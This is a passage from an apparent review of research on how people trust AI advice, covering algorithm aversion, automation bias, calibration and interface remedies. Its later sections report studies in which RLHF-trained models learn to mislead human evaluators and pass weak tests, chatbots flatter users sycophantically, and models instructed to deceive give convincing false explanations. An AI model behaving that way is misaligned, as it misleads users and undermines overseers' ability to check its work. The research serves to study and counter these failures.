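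*Robots in the moral loop* reports the same attitude in a field study in which participants received ethical advice about military decisions from a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others agreed with the robot but gave their own reasons.

However, advice can change people's minds even when they distrust it, as in the cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise cites growing evidence that moral advice from machines is about as influential as advice from people. In that paper's experiment, the researchers gave participants advice on a dilemma, with or without a supporting argument, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice swayed participants even without an argument, whichever source was named.

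*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, tested advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording of the question, and people's judgments shifted towards whichever side it took. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the advice and the adviser. These people had probably paid more attention than most, so the effect on a distracted user could differ.

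Researchers disagree about whether giving reasons makes an AI's advice more influential. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations with reasons shifted moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, while its recommendations without reasons had less effect. If reasons matter, people may be evaluating the argument and setting aside their doubts about the machine, which would count as the kind of checking that Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. Otherwise, people facing a hard choice may simply welcome a recommendation from any source, without such checking.

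When an AI writes its own advice, people often rate it highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers by the language model GPT-4 with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) adds that people's initial preference for human advice weakened as they saw more of the AI's. The Psychologist reports that participants in a study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues rated moral evaluations by an AI as more trustworthy than those by humans. These comparisons are weak evidence of how people view machines as such, because the texts differed as well as their authors. People may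 trust a fluent answer from an AI even if they would not trust "AI moral advice" in general.

High trust ratings don't guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more flattering. Yet the amounts of real money donated did not differ detectably between the three groups.

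People can therefore be influenced more or less than their stated trust suggests, but most researchers measure only stated trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI. Of these, 24 relied entirely on participants' self-reports, and only two entirely on behaviour.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and had them pick one of five guides for each: an AI, a voice assistant, a friend or classmate, an adult or a priest. The students mostly chose the AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Those with less trust in people chose the AI more often. Because they had to pick a guide each time, students who distrusted priests, adults and classmates may have chosen the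 AI without trusting it much. The result therefore may not contradict the finding of Scholz and colleagues that people who trust others tend to trust technology too.

### Cooperating with a bot

Cooperation games come closer than questions about advice to testing whether people expect a machine to treat them well, because questions about advice mix competence with honesty. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes a game like the prisoner's dilemma, but played over many rounds so that both players do best in the long run by cooperating. The researchers used a bot that was better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, as long as it posed as a person.

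When people knew they were playing with a bot, they cooperated with it less than they did with another human. This did not change over 50 rounds, even though the bot's strategy would have benefited them both. Telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that people "just stuck to their prejudice".

Goldman's account suggests that a good record should outweigh doubts about a source, but in Rahwan's experiment it did not. Players may have cooperated less for reasons unrelated to trust, since a bot, unlike a person, has no use for the points it loses when it is betrayed. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that people expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human ones but were more willing to exploit them. If the players in Rahwan's experiment felt the same way, many of them trusted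 the bot to cooperate and took advantage of it.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

Two well-known lines of research seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer human or machine judgement. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. Their participants could stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen it outperform the human.

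In experiments reported by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in 2019, participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revised them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation.

Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible because their experiments differed. Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail, and they compared it with other people, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, so some algorithm aversion may be ordinary overconfidence in one's own judgment.

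Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann offered another explanation in a 2007 review, arguing that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but expect other people to make mistakes. A machine's error is therefore more surprising and damages trust more. Li and colleagues describe a related "machine heuristic", a tendency in some people to assume that machines are safer and more trustworthy than humans.

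Even a user who learns sensibly from evidence could swing from too much trust to too little if they started with such an expectation. Suppose a machine and a human adviser are both right 85% of the time. The user thinks there is a 95% chance that the machine is nearly perfect, with 99% accuracy, and a 5% chance that it is faulty, with 60% accuracy. They think the human is equally likely to be 90% or 80% accurate. Bayes' rule then gives the following expectations:

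| What the user has seen | Expected accuracy of the machine | Expected accuracy of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 97% | 85% |
| One error | 73% | 83% |
| One error, then five correct answers | 93% | 85% |

A user who would be right 80% of the time alone should always follow a machine that is right 85% of the time. Instead, the user in this example abandons it after one error, then returns to it with too much confidence after five correct answers. They make this mistake because they started out considering only two possibilities, that the machine was nearly perfect or that it was faulty, and not that it might be somewhere in between.

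Trust falls only when users see the machine make an error. When they cannot check its answer, as with the two medicines, they keep the high expectations they began with. Aversion should be more common where mistakes are obvious, such as in navigation or weather forecasting, and there it may lead people to give up a system that still performs better than they do.

People do not always turn against a machine that makes errors. The machine-like choosers in Colombatto and Fleming's pattern task were right only about 60% to 75% of the time, yet participants kept judging the machine more confident than the person. But nobody told participants which choices were wrong, and they probably missed many errors because the patterns were faint.

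Whether people show aversion or appreciation depends on the task. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a human. This fits the findings that people prefer machines for factual questions and are suspicious of them on moral ones. Regardless of how accurate the particular chatbot is, someone who treats the question about the two medicines as a factual one may prefer the chatbot, while someone who thinks the answer depends on their own medical history may prefer a pharmacist.

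## Experiments on whether reliance follows a system's accuracy

If people quickly learned from experience how accurate a chatbot and a pharmacist were, their initial preference for one or the other would matter little. Researchers have tested how well people learn this, mostly using systems that make mistakes but that nobody built or trained to mislead. Ideally, people would rely heavily on accurate systems and only lightly on inaccurate ones.

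### How slowly experience teaches

If a system fails at random in 1% of uses, about 37% of people who use it 100 times will see no failures (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Their experience will be the same as if the system were perfect.

A user who wants to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time needs to see about 300 uses in a row without a failure, because a system that fails 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting through that many. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the user needs about 3,000. At ten questions a day, that would take ten months, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

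These figures assume that the user notices every failure. If the answers are hard to check and the user notices only one failure in five, the run must be five times as long.

| Failure rate to rule out | Uses needed if the user notices every failure | Uses needed if the user notices one failure in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | about 150 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 15,000 |

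Choosing between two good systems by experience is also hard. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 2%, and a user tries each 100 times, the worse system will produce more failures only about 60% of the time. Otherwise the two will tie or the better one will look worse. Real failures also cluster in particular subjects, so a long run of correct answers about cooking is weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions about medicines.

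Lucas and colleagues report that people respond more to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. But people can learn slowly even when failures are common, as Erlei and colleagues found in an experiment based on Akerlof's market for lemons. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a photograph showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were 90% accurate and bad ones 15%, and three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

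Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. The researchers then replaced all ten systems, so participants could learn how common bad systems were but not which ones to avoid. When three systems were bad, one picked at random would be right about 68% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems should therefore have delegated every decision. When nine were bad, a random pick would be right about 23% of the time, so they should never have delegated.

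Participants' estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number when few systems were bad and underestimated it when many were. They delegated less when more systems were bad, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been. Participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were, counting both those who saw accuracy labels and those who did not.

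### When people stop checking

People can also learn from experience with a machine to stop looking for its mistakes. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. But people noticed the failures easily when they had only the gauges to watch, so the misses were due to how they divided their attention.

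Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be sensible, though psychologists call it complacency. If checking an output takes one minute and a missed failure wastes 50, then checking a machine that fails 1% of the time prevents an average loss of half a minute, which is less than the minute it takes. At a failure rate of 5%, it prevents an average loss of two and a half minutes, so checking is well worthwhile. But a user who has stopped checking won't notice when the rate rises from 1% to 5%.

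Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in a similar simulation in 1999. People without an automated aid monitored better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that they knew to be fully accurate. A chatbot user often has no second instrument to check, so these experiments probably understate how many errors such a user would miss.

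### Good advisers and bad ones

Lie detection is a useful test because people are poor at it and a machine can be much better. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector on ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations. The detector was right 89% of the time for half of the participants and 54% of the time for the other half, and participants knew how accurate theirs was. It rated each statement on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants then rated the statement themselves on the same scale.

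The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a person who rated every statement ten points too high would be badly calibrated but have the same AUC.

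The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, while the people it advised reached 0.76, so they would have done better by copying its ratings. With the poor detector, participants reached 0.57 against the detector's 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues had no group that judged the statements unaided. Since people usually do only slightly better than chance on their own, the accurate detector almost certainly helped its users, though much less than it could have. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, a model was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

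Overconfidence explains part of the loss. When asked whether they or the detector performed better, people with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly higher on average. They also moved the detector's "lie" ratings about 17 points towards truth on a 100-point scale, but its "truth" ratings only about 3 points towards lie. This fits Levine's view that people believe others by default.

The researchers also found that people departed most from the detector's most confident accusations. This is partly an effect of the rating scale, because someone who ignored the detector would be further from an extreme rating than from a middling one. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one, and participants could not have used the detector's confidence to pick out its mistakes.

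People can also rely far too much on a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, rated their confidence, heard a robot agree or disagree, and chose again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes but didn't tell them that its advice was random.

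| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial choices that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Choices reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their choices when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text.

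Participants had some reason to defer. They were only about 55% confident in their first choices, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 85% of the time. When the two disagree, that person should put the chance that the robot is right at 69%, so changing their mind makes sense. The error is in believing the robot is that accurate, and participants had no feedback that could have corrected it. They also took their own confidence into account, keeping the choices they felt surer of, and they reversed wrong choices more readily than right ones. None of them faced a real decision to kill, and Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with trained soldiers, police officers and medical staff.

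In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues tested reliance in what seemed to be a real emergency. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, including those who had seen it navigate badly. Dietvorst's participants had avoided an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, but they had time to compare its record with a human's. Robinette's participants had to choose quickly, and some may have thought that an emergency robot would be better at leading them out of a building than at guiding them to a room.

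People thus underused a lie detector that was better than they were and overused a robot that was worse than they were. In both cases they seem to have acted on their beliefs about how well they and the machine could do the task. When those beliefs are wrong, people's reliance can closely match what they believe without matching the machine's accuracy.

### The gap between a language model's confidence and its readers'

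A language model produces a rough measure of how likely its answer is to be correct, such as the probability it assigns to the option it chooses, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information the text conveys to people. They showed participants three models' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

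The calibration gap is how much less closely readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's internal confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much less well readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's does. Suppose a model gives four answers with internal confidence of 95%, 90%, 55% and 50%, and a reader who finds all four explanations equally fluent puts 85% on each. The reader is too confident on average, since the model's own figures average 72.5%, and cannot tell that the last two answers are doubtful.

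Readers overestimated how accurate the answers were when they saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This pattern follows from Kubsch's argument. A person's long explanation may be some evidence of knowledge, because someone who knows little soon runs out of things to say, but a language model can lengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

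Newer models have replaced those that Steyvers and colleagues tested, so either gap may have widened or narrowed. More accurate models would make readers' high confidence better justified on average, but would not by themselves help readers find the remaining wrong answers. As errors become rarer, they also become harder to learn about from experience.

### Explanations that users can check

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations raised trust overall without giving users the help in spotting bad answers that many designers hope for. This benefits people who would otherwise have ignored a good system, but harms those who should have doubted a bad answer.

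Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, draws the same distinction from earlier research and adds that explanations can raise users' confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

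A chatbot might tell someone taking two medicines that they are safe together because the liver breaks them down by different routes. Most users cannot check that, but if the chatbot linked to the manufacturer's leaflet and marked the relevant sentence, users who opened the link could compare the answer with an independent source.

Users' sense of whether they trust a system the right amount is little help in judging whether they do. In Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, those who trusted their system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance. The survey did not measure the systems' performance, so some of these people may have been right. But if this belief simply comes with trusting a system, the people who trust too much will be the least likely to suspect it.

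### Stated uncertainty

Another remedy is to show users how sure the system is. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues worded each explanation to match the model's internal confidence, using uncertain language when confidence was low. This narrowed both gaps for all three models, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. Readers evidently can use such language when it is informative, but Ulmer and colleagues found that in commercial models it often is not.

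In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began some answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. This gain seemed to come from participants relying less on the tool's wrong answers, though they still accepted some of them.

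The benefit is limited by how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to realistic factual questions with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85. Like Anna, a model can be well calibrated on average and still unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. No current language model can match the perfect signal given by SAM, the submarine adviser whose voice rose whenever it was wrong.

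An imperfect signal can still be useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. It marks 30 of its answers as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong. These marks have an AUC of 0.70, the bottom of the range above. A user who follows the model on the 70 unmarked questions will get 60 right. If the user answers the other 30 unaided and gets 65% of them right, the total is 79.5, compared with 75 for following the model every time. A user who can only guess between two options gains nothing on average, because half of the doubtful answers were already right.

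A standard notice that AI can make mistakes does much less, because it appears beside good and bad answers alike. It may lower trust overall, which would help if users trusted the system too much on average. In the example above, a user who answered every question alone because of the notice would score 65 if they did as well on the other questions.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's advice. In a task about planning healthy meals, some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which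 gives companies a reason not to use them.

Deciding first does not by itself keep people from deferring to a machine. Holbrook and colleagues' participants always chose and rated their confidence before they heard the robot, yet they reversed most of the choices it disputed. A first answer gives people something to compare with the advice, and a disagreement shows them what to recheck. Unlike someone planning a meal, who can go back to the ingredients, these participants had nothing to recheck, because the mark was gone from the image and they remembered it only faintly.

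Asking people to decide first could also make them cling to their own answers. They would then rely less on good advice as well as bad, and would be no better at telling the two apart. The method should therefore help most where users know something about the subject and can look at the evidence again. A user with no idea of the answer to the question about two medicines would only be recording a guess.

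### Telling users how accurate a system is

If people's reliance on a machine depends on what they believe about it, telling them its true accuracy should help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Only half of the 545 participants learned the AI's score.

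| AI's accuracy | Guesses switched to the AI's: score hidden | Guesses switched to the AI's: score shown | Change in people's accuracy: score hidden | Change in people's accuracy: score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the score was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally, expecting each to be right about 60% of the time. Learning the score made them rely less on the two poor advisers and prevented the loss of accuracy that the worst one had caused, though the changes for the 40% adviser were too small to distinguish from chance. It made no difference with the best adviser, because that adviser was as good as they had expected. Disclosing the score therefore helped people tell better systems from worse ones, but not pick out an adviser's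 wrong answers, since a single score applied to all five of its answers.

People who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have been right a third of the time. Avoiding bad advice also gained them little, because the transcripts the AI got wrong were hard for people too, and unaided participants were right on about 28% of them. As in Ben's case, knowing that a system is weak is most useful to someone who does better than the system on the cases it gets wrong.

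In the lemons experiment, Erlei and colleagues showed some participants a label indicating whether each system had scored high or low on an accuracy test. The label was only partly informative. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented products that do well in tests and badly in use. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, while a high score was weaker evidence of a good system when more of the systems were bad.

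| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score that were good | Extra correct decisions out of ten with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels led people to give good systems a larger share of the decisions they delegated, but did not detectably change how often they delegated. This improvement in telling good systems from bad faded when most systems were bad, because three out of four high scores were then misleading and people kept delegating when they would have done better alone.

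Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but had complete information and so could always identify the good one. They made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people with no information. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to the good system, which was right 90% of the time, and so made about five fewer correct decisions out of 30 than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, prefer to stay in control, or suspect risks that the figures leave out. Real buyers would often be right to suspect such risks, since makers choose which results to publish.

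Users also have to notice information about a system's reliability when it matters. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked people to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could study the picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began, while people who inspected the pictures themselves in the storm were right about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability.

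Among participants who had only the indicator, the share of inspections done by hand rose from 15% to 22%, which could be due to chance. Others also received a warning when they kept choosing the drone in the storm. With a short message, "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes each raised it only to about 40%. The group with the written message also became better at telling damaged roads from undamaged ones than the group with no warning. Its overall accuracy was higher too, at 72% against 60%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

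Some people may have kept using the drone because it was faster and they had a time limit, rather than because they trusted it. The weather also never improved, so the experiment could not show whether people would have gone back to the drone once it was reliable again. If they had kept avoiding it, the warning would have lowered their reliance without making that reliance follow the drone's accuracy.

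The researchers could program the warning to appear only in storms because they already knew that the drone did worse than people in those conditions. A chatbot's maker can measure how often its system is wrong about medicines, but seldom knows how well a particular user would do without it. A parent with no one to ask and a nurse with a reference book would need different warnings about the same answer.

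## Experiments with systems that mislead their users

A warning about a system's accuracy presents its errors as accidental. A chatbot can also mislead people systematically, because someone instructed it to or because its training rewarded whatever answers people approved of. Such training can make a chatbot misleading even if nobody intends it, and it tends to remove the mistakes that people would notice.

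### Training that rewards looking right

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or choose between pairs of them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how training on human feedback can go wrong. Developers want correct answers, but raters with limited time can only reward answers that look correct to them. They overlook subtle errors and favour text that is assertive, long or flattering. The reward model copies these weaknesses, and the language model learns to exploit them.

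Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on questions they can check. On questions they can't check, they approve 80% of polished answers and 50% of plain ones, whether or not the answers are right. Being right then raises approval by 80 percentage points on the first kind of question but has no effect on the second, where polish raises it by 30 points. Training the model to win approval would therefore make it more accurate on questions where people could already catch its mistakes, and more convincing on the rest.

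Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, since a model might instead learn tricks that earn high scores from the reward model but don't fool people. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for judging correctly, and neither knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

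| Task | Change in outputs approved | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

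The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. People approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models' accuracy hardly improved. In the second row, readers did worse than chance.

The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. After RLHF, the model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Before RLHF, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers easily spotted. The later programs were harder to read and passed the students' own tests while failing others. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on simple tests.

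### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that software errors may explain much of the earlier paper's result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the model saw fewer than 500 in training. They estimate that this was too little to determine the right answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage. Since neither model could usually tell which answer was right, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

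When the critics supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging. The original training had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team answered that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

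The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it leaves the evidence about people largely unaffected. When training rewarded a model for sounding right but gave it little means of being right, people looking for errors accepted many more of them. Models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. The harm therefore depends on what the training rewards and how well the raters can check the model's answers.

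The original experiment also tested whether specialists could detect the problem by examining the model's internal activity. One method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. This is evidence against the view that machines are easier to check than people, although the experiment tested only one method.

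### Flattery

The models in Wen's experiment were small even for their time. Evidence from larger and newer models comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its users or flatter them excessively. Sycophancy can have the same cause as the misleading behaviour in Wen's experiment. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of truth. The paper also cites research in which some models complied with illogical medical requests every time.

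A chatbot can agree with users even when they don't ask it to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" They are likely to get a yes, and would probably also get one if they asked whether films were getting shorter. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that two medicines are safe together may learn less than someone who asks whether they are safe together.

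Users also can't reliably check an answer by challenging it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the researchers asked "Are you sure?" without offering new evidence. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, though they could not examine the models' workings. When an answer changes, the user can't tell whether the chatbot corrected a mistake or changed its answer only because it was challenged.

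*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, approved of what users had done. The test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted reply to each post said the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

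Suppose half of a chatbot's users are in the right and half are in the wrong, and the chatbot tells 95% of the first group and 51% of the second that they are in the right. Only about 65% of the people it reassures would actually be in the right. If a blunt friend reassured the same 95% but only 10% of those in the wrong, the figure would be about 90%. The chatbot's approval is therefore weak evidence, even though it sounds the same as the friend's.

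Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified, and told participants about this only afterwards.

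| Effect of agreement, compared with disagreement | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1 to 7) | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Trust in the AI's competence (0 to 7) | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Trust in the AI's morality (0 to 7) | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Participants judged the chatbot more honest when it took their side, as measured by the morality questions about its truthfulness and integrity. They also did not seem to notice the flattery, since they described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one.

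These experiments compared two slanted advisers and had no group that got balanced advice or no advice, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. People may also have trusted the critical chatbot less because it condemned them unfairly. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the right, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved its support.

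Cheng and colleagues added an experiment when they published the work in *Science* in 2026. In it, 801 people read the same machine-written replies but believed that either a person or an AI had written them. Replies that agreed with participants again made them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The supposed author made no detectable difference to either effect. Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

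Sycophantic chatbots have a similar effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those who talked to a disagreeable one became less so. They saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased. The researchers call this failure to notice sycophancy "blindness to sycophantic AI", as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while its validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

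One conversation may be too short for people to recognize that a chatbot is flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The title states the main conclusion about longer use. If that conclusion holds, people who get used to a flattering chatbot may turn less often to friends who could correct what it tells them.

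These results qualify the idea that people apply human cues to machines by mistake. People also like hearing from other people that they are right, and the label made no detectable difference to how much agreement swayed them. But people may encounter more flattery from chatbots, because a chatbot can flatter millions of users separately, while a person who flatters everyone may lose credibility when friends compare what they were told.

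### Systems instructed to mislead

Other researchers have told a model to deceive. Valdemar Danry and colleagues had people judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes gave the wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts misled people more when the AI explained them, and deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. A deceiver can invent reasons that are more convincing than the real ones. Participants found an explanation less credible when it did not logically support the verdict, but neither a habit of careful thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected them from being misled.

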